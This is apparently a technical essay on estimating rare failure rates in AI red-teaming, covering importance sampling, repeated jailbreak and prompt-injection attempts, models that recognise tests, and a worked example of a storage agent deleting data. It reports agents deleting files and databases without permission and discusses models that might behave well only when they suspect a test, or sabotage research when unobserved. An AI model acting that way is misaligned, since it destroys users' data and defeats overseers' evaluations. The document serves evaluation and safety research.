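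Even after testers find a breach, their estimates of how likely the input is, and how likely the breach is given that input, can each be wrong by a huge factor. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, had a language model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective as attacks. They estimated how often several small models would comply. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Phi-4, an open model from Microsoft, the estimated failure rate was 5 × 10^(−12) for the original wording and 1.5 × 10^(−3) for the worst rewording, which is 300 million times as high. Nobody can check a rate as low as the first, but direct sampling confirmed that the rewordings with the highest estimates produced harmful replies sooner. A tester who measured only the original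 wording might have declared the whole class safe.

### After no failures in n runs

Often the tester runs a class many times and sees no failure at all. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np). This chance falls to 5 percent when np = −log 0.05, which is almost exactly 3. With 95 percent confidence, then,

failure rate < 3/n

For 99 percent confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports an upper bound of 5.3 in a million after a million evaluations without a failure. This is slightly higher than 4.6 in a million because it matches a two-sided 99 percent interval, which allows only a 0.5 percent chance of error on the upper side.

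The bound applies only to the distribution that the tester sampled. A million clean runs of one prompt are weak evidence about its rewordings. The tester can also use the bound to check how often the scenarios excluded by a floor cause failures. If 3,000 random scenarios from the excluded 2 percent produce no failure, their combined failure rate is probably below 0.1 percent. A billion conversations would include 20 million from that 2 percent, so this rate still allows up to 20,000 failures, and the sample can't rule out a rare catastrophe.

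Separating class probability from failure rate greatly reduces the number of runs needed. In the example with two expected failures, a tester who drew conversations at random would need 1.5 billion clean runs to rule out a rate that high, but would need only about 100 runs within the class to find that roughly a fifth of them fail. The tester must then get the class probability of 10^(−8) from the reference distribution. Direct counting can rarely measure a probability that small, and deployment simulation can only measure rates down to about one message in 200,000.

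Measuring a rate p takes more runs than bounding it. For a standard error of 10 percent of the rate, the tester needs about 100/p runs, which is 10 million for a rate of 10^(−5) and 100 billion for 10^(−9).

### Importance sampling

Importance sampling reduces this number. The tester draws scenarios from a distribution Q in which breaches are common, and then corrects for having done so:

estimated P(breach) = (1/N) Σ b(xᵢ) × P(xᵢ)/Q(xᵢ)

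Here x₁ to x_N are the scenarios drawn from Q, P is the reference distribution, and b is 1 for a breach and 0 otherwise. The ratio P/Q is the weight of a scenario. If a class has a probability of one in a million under P and one in ten under Q, each breach in it has a weight of 10^(−5). Among 1,000 draws, about 100 fall in the class. If 40 of those are breaches, the estimate is 40 × 10^(−5) / 1,000, or 4 × 10^(−7). Sampling directly from P would take 2.5 million runs, on average, to produce one such breach.

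The ideal Q is the reference distribution conditioned on a breach. It has the lowest relative entropy to the reference of any distribution that makes a breach certain. Every draw from it would be a breach with importance weight P(B), so a single draw would give P(B) exactly. But the tester would have to know P(B) to construct this distribution, so practical methods only approximate it.

A poor approximation can give a wrong estimate without any warning. Suppose a breach can happen by two routes, each with a probability of one in a million, and the tester has found only the first. As a precaution, the tester draws one scenario in ten from P and the rest from around the first route. In 1,000 draws, the second route has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing, so the tester nearly always reports half the true rate. If it does appear, its weight of 10 raises the estimate to about 1 percent, which is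 5,000 times the true rate. These rare overestimates offset the usual underestimates, so the estimate is correct only when averaged over many repetitions.

Yang and colleagues call this problem under-coverage. Testers usually check for very uneven weights, but they can't detect the missing route this way because they can calculate weights only for the scenarios they drew. Kim and colleagues and Angell and colleagues both mix in draws from P in some form, which limits the size of the weights but doesn't find the missing route. A red team should therefore run several different searches before it trusts an estimate from any of them.

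### Estimating how often a bad input arrives

Some methods estimate how much of an input distribution leads to a breach. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2025) posed this problem for small models that always choose the most likely token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) studied similar models, with target rates between 10^(−9) and 10^(−5). Importance sampling often found no input that caused the rarest outputs and estimated their probability as exactly zero, which a reader could mistake for proof of safety.

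Parulekar and Liu also show that the best method depends on which kind of error is worse. Their own method usually did better when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally. An older method that tends to overestimate did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. That heavier penalty seems right for a harm like a destroyed database, so a tester should prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

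Kim and colleagues applied importance sampling to larger models, using school maths problems with changeable names and numbers. Each template had about 100,000 equally likely variants, and they counted a failure when the majority vote among several answers was wrong. The failures were very unevenly spread. In a problem about juggling coloured balls, 82 percent of the failures by gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

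Their method uses such patterns. After each batch, it raises the probability of the values that appeared in failures and draws the next batch from the new distribution. In the best case, it needed 156 times fewer runs than direct sampling for the same precision. On one template, it separated two models that both scored above 99.9 percent, with failure rates of 0.025 and 0.061 percent. But if a batch contains no failures, the distribution doesn't change, so the method can't start adapting when breaches are very rare. Kim and colleagues had to leave out the combinations of model and template that failed too rarely.

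Outside testers of commercial models usually see only the replies. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for these testers that replaces one rare event with a chain of more common ones. The main breach studied in the paper was a reply of at least 20,000 tokens, which wastes computing power. The program sends 1,000 random prompts and keeps the 100 with the longest replies. It then varies those prompts to get a new group whose replies are all at least as long as the shortest of those 100 replies, and repeats the selection.

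Each selection keeps a tenth of the group, so it multiplies the estimate by 0.1. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on a high reasoning setting, the required length rose from 878 tokens to 1,719 and then 8,118. About a third of the final group passed 20,000 tokens, which gives an estimate of 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or 1 in 3,000. The whole process took 3,700 prompts. Direct sampling with the same number of prompts would have produced about one reply that long.

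The method depends on a score that shows progress towards the breach. Length is naturally such a score, but an agent has either deleted a database or not. A tester would have to define stages, such as finding the database, obtaining permission and issuing the command, and the search could miss an agent that skipped a stage.

The results also depend heavily on the reference distribution. Eshra and colleagues generate 40-token prompts from random numbers, using the vocabulary of a "surrogate" language model. When they replaced one surrogate with another, the estimated failure rate for Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B fell from 54.5 percent to 0.93 percent. They present these figures as a common standard for comparing models, not as estimates of how often users will meet the failure. They checked the method against direct sampling only at failure rates high enough for direct sampling to work.

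### Estimating how often one input ends in a breach

Other methods hold the input fixed and estimate how often the model's random choice of tokens leads to a breach. P is then the model's own distribution over replies, and Q is usually that of a less safe version of the same model. Angell and colleagues create this version by *activation steering*. They average the model's internal activity separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add the difference to that activity as the model writes. Yang and colleagues instead retrain the model to fail more often, with a penalty on its relative entropy from the original to discourage failures the original would never produce.

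In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blend a model with a copy whose tendency to refuse has been disabled. They measure the failure rate for blends that fail often, then extend the trend to estimate the rate for the unaltered model. The trend is nearly a straight line on a logarithmic scale in their tests, but they warn that it may not hold elsewhere.

Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, use a technique from molecular simulation that leaves the model unaltered. The model starts many replies with equal weights. At intervals, the program groups the unfinished replies by how likely they seem to end in a breach. It copies replies in groups that have few and drops some from crowded groups, while keeping each group's total weight the same. For example, a reply with a weight of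 1/1,000 might become ten copies with weights of 1/10,000 each. The estimated probability of a breach is the total weight of the finished replies that breach. Poor grouping makes the estimate vary more between runs, but it stays correct on average.

| Source | Models tested | Lowest rate checked, roughly | Saving over direct sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angell and colleagues | Five small open chat models | 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
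| Pernice and Aranguri | Qwen 3 4B | 1 in 100,000 | Up to 30 times fewer |
| Liu and colleagues | A story writer with 33 million parameters | 1 in 80,000 | About 2 times fewer, with good grouping |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 (2.6 billion parameters) | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times less computation below 1 in 10 million |

The savings in the last column measure different things. Yang and colleagues reached one in a billion mainly by testing whether a chosen token appears in a reply, because they could calculate the true rate of that event precisely. Their example of an agent that deletes important data is only an illustration. Their estimates for the rarest events in GPT-2 could be off by a factor of about 16 (the average 95th-percentile error). Pernice and Aranguri measured how well their method separates requests that fail at least once in 100,000 runs from those that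 never do, an easier task than estimating the failure rate.

Liu and colleagues' best averages came within a few percent of their reference rate, but the standard deviation between single runs was larger than the rate itself. The reference rate rests on only about 13 toxic stories in a million, so a difference of a few percent is well within its margin of error. With their method, a red team that revised its breach rule halfway through would not have to start again. When Liu and colleagues widened the definition of toxicity after sampling, they could reuse the old samples. With the widest definition, the better weighted ensembles were off by 1 or 2 percent, while the two methods that sample from an altered distribution underestimated the rate by about 60 percent.

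Grading errors matter more when harmful replies are rarer. Angell and colleagues sent 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. A judge flagged at least one reply as harmful for 1.6 percent of the requests when the model answered each once, and for 74 percent when it answered each 10,000 times. But a judge that wrongly flags only one harmless reply in 10,000 could account for most of the 74 percent.

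Most of these methods also require access to the model's weights or token probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The experiments cover only single replies, so they don't show how well any of the methods would work on an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

### Forecasting the worst request

A tester who has estimated failure rates for a thousand requests still doesn't know what the worst of a million will look like. Jones and colleagues forecast it with extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in a big sample. Their method has four steps:

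1. Estimate the failure rate p of every request in a test set.
2. Convert each rate to a score, −log(−log p), which is higher for riskier requests.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line that relates each score to the logarithm of the share of requests scoring at least as high.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n. The score at that point gives the forecast for the riskiest of n requests.

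The straight line follows from assuming that the scores have a *Gumbel* tail, one of three shapes that the extremes of many distributions approach. Jones and colleagues tested the method on automatically written requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used test sets of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 requests, for two Claude 3-era models and their base versions. In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which they could calculate without generating any replies.

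The Gumbel method's forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000 were within a factor of ten of the true value 86 percent of the time. Across all settings, the share was 72 percent, and the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28 percent missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It underestimated the risk in 72 percent of cases, compared with 34 percent for the Gumbel method.

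Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each request gets one reply. This chance can be high even if no single request fails often, which is another reason not to judge a class by its worst member alone.

Angell and colleagues later replaced the single harmful sentence with their own importance-sampling estimates, which count any harmful reply. Using 30 percent of their 7,725 reworded requests, they closely predicted the worst failure rates in the other 70 percent. The test was fairly easy because the second group was only a little over twice as large as the first, and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

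The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test set, so they can't account for the requests that a new tool brings, and neither can usage logs. They also rely on ten data points, so a different test set can give a noticeably different line, and a small one may not reach the true tail. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts up to three orders of magnitude beyond the test set and expect the method to extend further, but going from 1,000 requests to a billion would take six orders of magnitude.

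## Attackers and systems that recognise tests

The estimates so far assume that scenarios arise by chance and that a system fails as often in a test as in ordinary use. But attackers choose their scenarios, and a model that recognises a test may behave differently. In either case, a tester can badly underestimate the danger even with an accurate reference distribution for ordinary use.

### Scenarios that someone picks

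Suppose a refund agent pays the wrong person whenever a request combines certain details, which happens in one honest request in 10 million. A shop that handles 100,000 requests a year would see that combination by accident about once a century. A fraudster who discovers it can use it the same day and keep using it. The fraudster chooses the combination because it works, so its rarity among honest requests does not protect the shop.

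Ordinary plausibility still matters for conditions that the attacker doesn't control. If the agent makes this mistake only while the payment service is down, the fraudster has to wait for an outage. A tester could therefore search freely over the attacker's part of the scenario and apply the plausibility floor only to the rest. This split is an inference from the finance method, and no red team seems to have tried it.

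For the part that the attacker does control, the tester can estimate what hostile people usually do, limit the attacker's resources, or search for the worst case without a floor. Estimating what hostile people do means giving them their own reference distribution:

P(scenario) = (1 − h) × P_ordinary(scenario) + h × P_hostile(scenario)

Here h is the share of tasks that come from people with hostile aims. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) similarly assumes that each incoming prompt is harmful with a fixed probability, and calculates the chance of at least one successful attack in a long stream of prompts. A developer could estimate h and P_hostile from records of past abuse. This should work fairly well for casual abuse, which many people attempt in similar ways, but it works poorly for determined attackers, who change their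 approach once the developer blocks it.

### Simulated attackers and simulated users

A tester without records of abuse can ask a language model to play people who might abuse the system. In *Persona Teaming*, Deng, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one such method, PersonaTeaming, on GPT-4o, which is now an old model. GPT-4o rewrote harmful requests from a public test set in the voice of a persona, either a red-teaming expert or an ordinary user such as a yoga instructor. It also answered the rewritten requests and judged whether the answers were unsafe. Each condition produced 2,000 prompts, and the study scored prompts as more varied when they shared fewer words.

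| Personas added to the baseline method | Prompts that succeeded | Variety score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 |
| Two fixed experts | 18% and 28% | 0.49 and 0.51 |
| Two fixed ordinary users | 13% and 13% | 0.60 and 0.54 |
| Experts generated to suit each request | 23% | 0.62 |
| Ordinary users generated to suit each request | 15% | 0.67 |

The simulated experts succeeded more often, while the simulated users wrote more varied prompts. The words most typical of successful prompts also differed between the groups. A red team that simulates only experts will therefore probably miss some prompts that simulated users would find. Deng and colleagues didn't measure whether the groups exposed different underlying weaknesses, so the evidence that they do is weaker.

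Neither set of personas gives a reference distribution. Even the yoga instructor's prompts start from a harmful request, so they are little help in estimating what ordinary customers ask. Deng and colleagues also warn that the personas can be stereotypical, and note that they did not design the method to reproduce what real people with those backgrounds would do.

### A budget in place of a probability

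A tester can consider which attacks are within an attacker's means instead of predicting which ones the attacker will choose. *Helpful to a Fault* (2026) gives a simulated attacker a maximum number of strategies and a maximum number of turns for each, then measures how soon the attacker first succeeds. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes limits on OpenAI's automated attacker, which may change one tool response or a set of unprivileged files, but not privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It can also query the target only a limited number of times.

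Limits like these serve the same purpose as a plausibility floor, since they exclude scenarios on grounds the tester states before the search. They still only roughly approximate real attackers. GPT-Red sometimes has access to the full record of the target's run, and often to the target's token probabilities, which most outsiders would not have.

Skill and money are also hard to measure on one scale. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) measures effort by computation and acknowledges that this may not fully reflect practical constraints such as delays. For future work, it recommends asking how much an outcome is worth to the attacker. A tester could use that value to set a budget for each harm. A thief is unlikely to spend 5,000 euros to obtain a 40-euro refund but might spend that much to steal a customer database.

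Searching for the worst case without a plausibility floor makes most sense for irreversible harms. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) discusses a case in which 6,000 attempts at prompt injection (hiding instructions in material that an AI system reads) all failed. He still advises against deploying a system in which a successful attack could cause irreversible damage, because someone with a more sophisticated approach might get through. By the 3/n rule, 6,000 independent failures put the success rate below 0.05 percent, but only for attempts of the same kind.

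An unlimited attacker will nearly always find some failure, so the result gives little help in deciding what to repair first. A limited attacker budget is probably the best default for a red team, with unlimited search reserved for a short list of irreversible harms.

### Repeated attempts

Any budget has to include the number of attempts. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) gives the formula for K independent attempts that each succeed with probability p:

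P(at least one success) = 1 − (1 − p)^K

If p is 1 percent, an attacker's chance of succeeding at least once is about 10 percent after 10 attempts, 63 percent after 100 and 95 percent after 300. If 50 people each make 100 attempts, about 32 of them will succeed. A failure rate that would be tolerable for accidents can therefore give a persistent attacker better than even odds.

Measured success often grows more slowly with repeated attempts than it would if the attempts were independent. In a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, strong attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7 percent of the time with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with 100, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. With independent attempts, the rates would have been 38 percent after ten and 99 percent after 100.

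The likely reason is that some targets are much easier than others. Suppose, as an extreme case, that one request in 100 always works and the rest never do. The average success rate is 1 percent, and an attacker who tries one randomly chosen request 100 times still has only a 1 percent chance of success. However, an attacker who learns from each failure could do better than the formula predicts. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends choosing the numbers of attempts before the test and reporting the results as a sequence, so that a tester can't pick the most flattering number afterwards.

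Attack success also depends heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reports that none of 200 attempts to attack Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment succeeded. When the model operated a graphical interface without added safeguards, the success rate rose from 17.8 percent on one attempt to 78.6 percent by the 200th. If the coding attempts were independent, the true success rate there could still be as high as about 1.5 percent per attempt, at 95 percent confidence.

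Both models are old now, and Anthropic says its later model Mythos 5 achieved the best result yet on a Gray Swan benchmark. But repeated attacks still matter for newer models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives an average success rate of 3.77 percent for attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol through material the agent reads. At that rate, the chance that at least one of ten independent attempts succeeds is about 32 percent. TechRepublic points out that such figures are not the probability of a breach in real use, which also depends on how many people attack and how often.

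### When the model recognises the test

A tester who gets the attacker right can still measure the wrong failure rate. If a model recognises a share r of the test runs as tests, then

measured rate = r × (rate when it recognises a test) + (1 − r) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose an agent fails in 5 percent of real tasks but never when it recognises a test, and it recognises 99 percent of tests. The measured failure rate is 0.05 percent, and 1,000 test runs would more likely than not produce no failures.

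A test can also overstate the danger. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) distinguishes noticing that an environment is simulated from noticing that a test concerns alignment. A model may take actions it would otherwise avoid because it thinks nothing around it is real, so the test overstates the danger. Recognising an alignment test may instead lead the model to behave better than usual, in which case the test understates the danger. Most of the models in that investigation considered in most runs whether the internet services they reached were simulated.

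The evidence that recognition changes behaviour is mixed. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced a measured bias in almost all of them. But a model may react differently when it works this out without being told. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an Anthropic experiment that altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to suppress its stated awareness of being tested. In some cases, the model then became more likely to misbehave. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which adding or removing statements of such awareness had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers.

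### Probable content, recognisable form

Williams and colleagues measured how easily GPT-5.2 could recognise different kinds of test. Separate copies of the model read finished runs and labelled each one as real use or an evaluation. Other monitors searched the written reasoning for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for any reasoning about how someone might be overseeing or grading it.

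| Source of the runs | Labelled as a test | States that it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| AIME, a maths competition | 99.93% | 0% | 1.5% |

Across the traditional tests, the detector labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of runs as tests. Simulated deployment, which reuses the openings of real conversations, was about as hard to recognise as real use. The AIME figures show that a model can identify a test when asked, even if it gave the question little thought while working.

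Judging by the detector's written reasoning, it relied mostly on obvious features of format, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. A plausibility floor wouldn't catch such features. To see why, separate a scenario's content c, meaning what the user wants and what is at stake, from its form f, which covers details such as file names, tool output and the user's style of typing. By Bayes' rule, the odds that the model faces a test are

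P(test | c, f) / P(real | c, f) = [P(test) / P(real)] × [P(c | test) / P(c | real)] × [P(f | c, test) / P(f | c, real)]

A floor on classes of scenario limits only how small P(c | real) can be. Requests to clear out an old folder may be common in real use, but if the test folder contains four neatly named files and every command returns clean output, the last ratio could be in the thousands, and those details would make the test obvious.

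A reverse stress test also raises the content ratio, because it concentrates on rare classes. If a class makes up 1 in 100,000 real tasks and 1 in 10 test runs, the ratio is 10,000. Even if only one run in 1,000 is a test and the test's form perfectly matches real use, a model that sees a task from this class is in a test with odds of about 10 to 1. The average logarithm of this ratio over the test runs is the relative entropy between the test's distribution of content and the reference distribution. A relative-entropy budget therefore also limits how much evidence of a test the content alone provides, on average, to a model that knows both distributions. No published experiment seems to have used a budget for this purpose.

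Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, call a model's recognition of a test *task-driven* when it comes from the content and *environment-driven* when it comes from the form. They argue that task-driven suspicion does little harm if real users bring the same tasks, since the model would be equally suspicious in real use. This argument does not cover scenarios that never occur, which is a good reason to keep a plausibility floor. For a class of scenarios that is rare but real, the tester should remove giveaways in the form and accept suspicion caused by the content.

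### Comparing real and simulated runs

The tester can check the form with a discriminator, a judge that compares a real run with a simulated run of the same task. OpenAI did this with its simulated tools for coding agents. The *realism win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge mistakes the simulated run for the real one, which is 50 percent if the judge is guessing. Both runs have the same content, so any difference the judge finds must come from the form.

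Souly and colleagues recreated tasks that staff at the UK AI Security Institute had given to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and closely copied its instructions and tools. Most models did worse than chance at picking out the simulated run, and the best was right 62 percent of the time. But the models could distinguish runs with an opportunity to sabotage safety research from ordinary coding, often because the stakes were so high.

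In *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) explain that judging runs in pairs works better than judging them singly, because their judge sometimes confidently called real coding sessions tests when it rated runs one at a time. They used the paired method on Petri-generated tests of whether a model cheats on coding tasks. Giving Petri real instructions, tool definitions and code raised the realism win rate from 4.6 to 32.8 percent. In a scenario about resisting shutdown, the same material left the rate near zero. Rewriting the scenario raised it to 15 percent, and then adding the material raised it to only 19.3 percent.

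A simulated run's realism score depends on which real runs it is compared with. Kissane and colleagues found that their judge rated harmful real conversations as less realistic than harmless ones. A tester who compares a simulated deletion with average office work is therefore partly measuring how unusual deletions are.

Newer models are harder to fool. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) had a copy of the tested model criticise each step of a simulation and choose the most realistic version. The win rate rose from 14 to 23 percent for Gemini 3.5 Flash and from 10 to 26 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gains were smaller for Opus 4.8 (from 2 to 7 percent) and GPT-5.5 (from 1 to 6 percent). On coding tasks, running the model inside a real coding tool also helped, and combining the two methods worked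 best for every model, though GPT-5.5 still reached only 9 percent.

The edits that made scenarios more realistic sometimes moved a test away from its intended subject. For GPT-5.5, the score for keeping to that subject fell from 0.88 to 0.73. The edits also changed how the models misbehaved. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps that nobody had asked for, because the realistic versions no longer contained the situations that had provoked them. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests that looked like routine work. A red team that makes a scenario more realistic therefore has to check that the scenario still belongs to the same class and measure its failure rate again.

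### What low detection leaves open

A model may notice that it is being tested without saying so. Donnelly and colleagues cite results from the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests when asked afterwards, and its successor, Opus 4.6, identified 45.5 percent. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned a test unprompted in only 2.3 percent of runs, down from 11.0 percent for Opus 4.5. A tester who counted only unprompted mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

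Efforts to make tests realistic can create the same illusion. In one of Ahlqvist and colleagues' experiments with Opus 4.7, the score for stated awareness fell from 19 percent of the maximum to under 1 percent, while the realism win rate rose only from 3 to 11 percent. The model had almost stopped mentioning tests, but it could still identify nearly nine in ten of them when it compared them with real conversations.

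Reading the model's internal activity doesn't yet solve this problem. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) found internal signals in six open-weight models that separated test prompts from real ones better than chance. The signals barely correlated with what the models wrote, and may partly reflect differences in subject matter between the two sets of prompts.

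Donnelly and colleagues checked this more directly by training a model to add a particular symbol to its answer whenever it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They could then use the symbol to identify the runs the model had recognised as tests. They tried three families of methods for detecting this recognition from the model's internal activity, but none worked reliably, even though the model relied on fairly obvious clues.

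A win rate near 50 percent is better evidence than silence, but it applies only to the judge and runs in the comparison. Kissane and colleagues used only 25 to 30 real transcripts per comparison, and a stronger judge may notice more. The average can also hide the runs that matter most. If the judge guesses on 98 percent of pairs and is always right about the 2 percent that contain a breach, it is right 51 percent of the time overall, which looks like chance in a sample of 1,000 pairs. A red team should calculate the win rate separately for runs that end in a breach.

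A model may also behave the same whether or not it recognises a test. Sonnet 4.5 cheated about as often in Kissane and colleagues' more realistic tests as in the others. But they caution that a model might change its behaviour only when it is more than 99 percent confident that it is in real use. Souly and colleagues similarly warn that a model might sabotage research only when it is very sure that nobody would catch it. Such a model would behave well in any test that it couldn't distinguish from real use, because it would still be unsure. It would misbehave only after seeing proof that its actions had real effects, such as a payment arriving at an outside bank, and a simulation may not be able to provide that proof.

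## A worked example with an agent that can delete data

Suppose a company wants an AI agent to manage its shared storage. Staff will send it about a million requests a year to tidy folders, move files and run backups, and the company mainly fears that it will delete data without permission. All the numbers for this agent are invented. The example also leaves out attackers and assumes that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in real use.

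### Setting up the test

A run ends in a breach if the agent deletes anything the user has not approved for deletion. In each test, a program compares the deletion log with a list of approved files. A class of scenarios counts as breaching if at least 1 percent of its runs end in a breach. The company would tolerate ten unapproved deletions in a million tasks, so the team sets the plausibility floor at the same rate, 1 in 100,000.

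The team suspects that three conditions matter:

- A: the instruction is unclear (10 percent of tasks).
- B: the backup tool returns an error (2 percent).
- C: the agent has write access to the storage (5 percent). Without it, deletion is impossible.

The team needs a rule for A, or somebody may count an order to destroy files as an unclear instruction. It can use the rule from *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a test of harmful actions by coding agents. The instruction must be one that a well-meaning user could plausibly have written, and it must not explicitly ask for the harm. "Prepare the directory for a clean run" qualifies, although a careless agent might interpret it too broadly. An order to delete every file in the directory, including files the agent's script didn't create, doesn't qualify because it explicitly asks for the harm.

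There is good evidence that agents change the wrong object more often when instructions are unclear. In *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, agents that acted on an instruction naming a unique target changed something else in 9.6 percent of runs. The figure was 75.1 percent when the instruction used a phrase like "the old one" that matched several objects. According to the paper, these rates don't predict how often incidents will happen, so they support only the direction of the difference between the invented failure rates below.

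Real incidents suggest that the worst damage comes from combinations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a user who authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. The agent couldn't find those names, so it ran a destructive cleanup on three other machines without asking. The instruction was clear, so this case resembles B and C without A. At the software company PocketOS, an agent trying to fix a credentials problem deleted a whole database. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* reports that the agent used an access token with much broader permissions than the token's purpose required.

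Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux on why GPT-5.6 deleted some users' files. Most often, the agent was running with full access and no sandbox, tried to change the setting that marks the user's home folder, and then deleted the real home folder by mistake. Incident reports like this show that such combinations occur, but not how often.

The team also has a contrived scenario, a forty-message role-play in which the agent has write access and must empty a disk to save a sinking submarine. The scenario has a probability of 10^(−9) per task and a failure rate of 90 percent.

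### What each search selects

If the three conditions are independent, the team can multiply their frequencies. For B and C without A, the probability is 0.02 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0009. The other classes follow in the same way:

| Conditions present | Probability per task | Failure rate | Deletions per 100,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No write access | 0.95 | 0 | 0 |
| C only | 0.0441 | 0.01% | 0.44 |
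| A and C | 0.0049 | 0.5% | 2.45 |
| B and C | 0.0009 | 4% | 3.60 |
| A, B and C | 0.0001 | 30% | 3.00 |
| Contrived role-play | 10^(−9) | 90% | 0.00009 |

The total is about 9.5 deletions per 100,000 tasks, or 95 a year. Different searches select different rows:

| Search | Rule | Selected scenario |
|---|---|---|
| No plausibility floor | Highest failure rate | Contrived role-play |
| Worst plausible case | Highest failure rate with a probability of at least 10^(−5) | A, B and C |
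| Most likely breach | Highest probability with a failure rate of at least 1% | B and C without A |

At a million tasks a year, the company would see the role-play about once in a thousand years. It would see all three conditions together about 100 times a year and lose data in 30 of those tasks. It would see a backup error with write access and a clear instruction 900 times a year and lose data in 36 of those tasks.

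The team would still select A, B and C as the worst plausible case if the floor were ten times higher or almost ten thousand times lower. The most likely breach is more sensitive to the limit on the failure rate. It would be A and C with a limit of 0.5 percent, and A, B and C with a limit of 5 percent.

Neither search selects the class A and C under the chosen limits, although it causes a quarter of all deletions. Its failure rate is half the limit, but it occurs five times as often as the class B and C. A team that repaired only the two selected scenarios would still have about 29 deletions a year.

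### When unclear instructions and tool errors coincide

Multiplying the frequencies assumes that instructions are just as clear when the backup tool fails as when it works. This is doubtful in an office, because a storage outage makes backups fail and also leads worried staff to send hurried messages.

Suppose 2 percent of tasks arrive during outages. In those tasks, the backup tool fails 70 percent of the time and the instruction is unclear 75 percent of the time. To keep the overall frequencies at 2 and 10 percent, the rates outside outages must be 0.61 and 8.67 percent. Even if A and B are independent both during outages and outside them, the share of tasks with both is

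0.02 × 0.70 × 0.75 + 0.98 × 0.0061 × 0.0867 ≈ 0.011

This is 1.1 percent, compared with 0.2 percent under full independence. The correlation between A and B is only about 0.21, but it more than doubles the number of deletions. Write access is still independent of both conditions here:

| Conditions present | Probability if A and B are independent | Probability if they coincide in 1.1% of tasks | Deletions per 100,000, independent | Deletions per 100,000, coinciding |
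|---|---|---|---|---|
| C only | 0.0441 | 0.04455 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| A and C | 0.0049 | 0.00445 | 2.45 | 2.22 |
| B and C | 0.0009 | 0.00045 | 3.60 | 1.80 |
| A, B and C | 0.0001 | 0.00055 | 3.00 | 16.50 |
| Total | 0.05 | 0.05 | 9.49 | 20.97 |

The combination of A, B and C is now the most likely breach as well as the worst plausible case. It becomes more likely than B and C alone once more than half of the tool errors come with an unclear instruction. This change in the most likely breach depends partly on how the team divides the classes. If the team had treated all backup errors with write access as one class, that class would have been the most likely breach both times, with a probability of 0.001. But its failure rate would have risen from 6.6 to 18.3 percent even though the agent had not changed.

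Nuclear engineers have long dealt with this problem. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) reports that common-cause failures are a significant reason safety systems become unavailable, because one cause can disable several components meant to back each other up. An NRC guide defines them as dependent failures whose causes the model doesn't explicitly include. In the example, the missing cause is the outage. Once the team adds outages as a condition, it can see that almost four fifths of the deletions happen in the 2 percent of tasks that arrive during them. Withdrawing write access during outages would prevent those deletions.

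### Which scenarios to run

The team should start with the combination of A, B and C, because about one run in three fails and engineers can quickly see what goes wrong. The combination of B and C should come next. The role-play can go on the separate list of findings below the floor.

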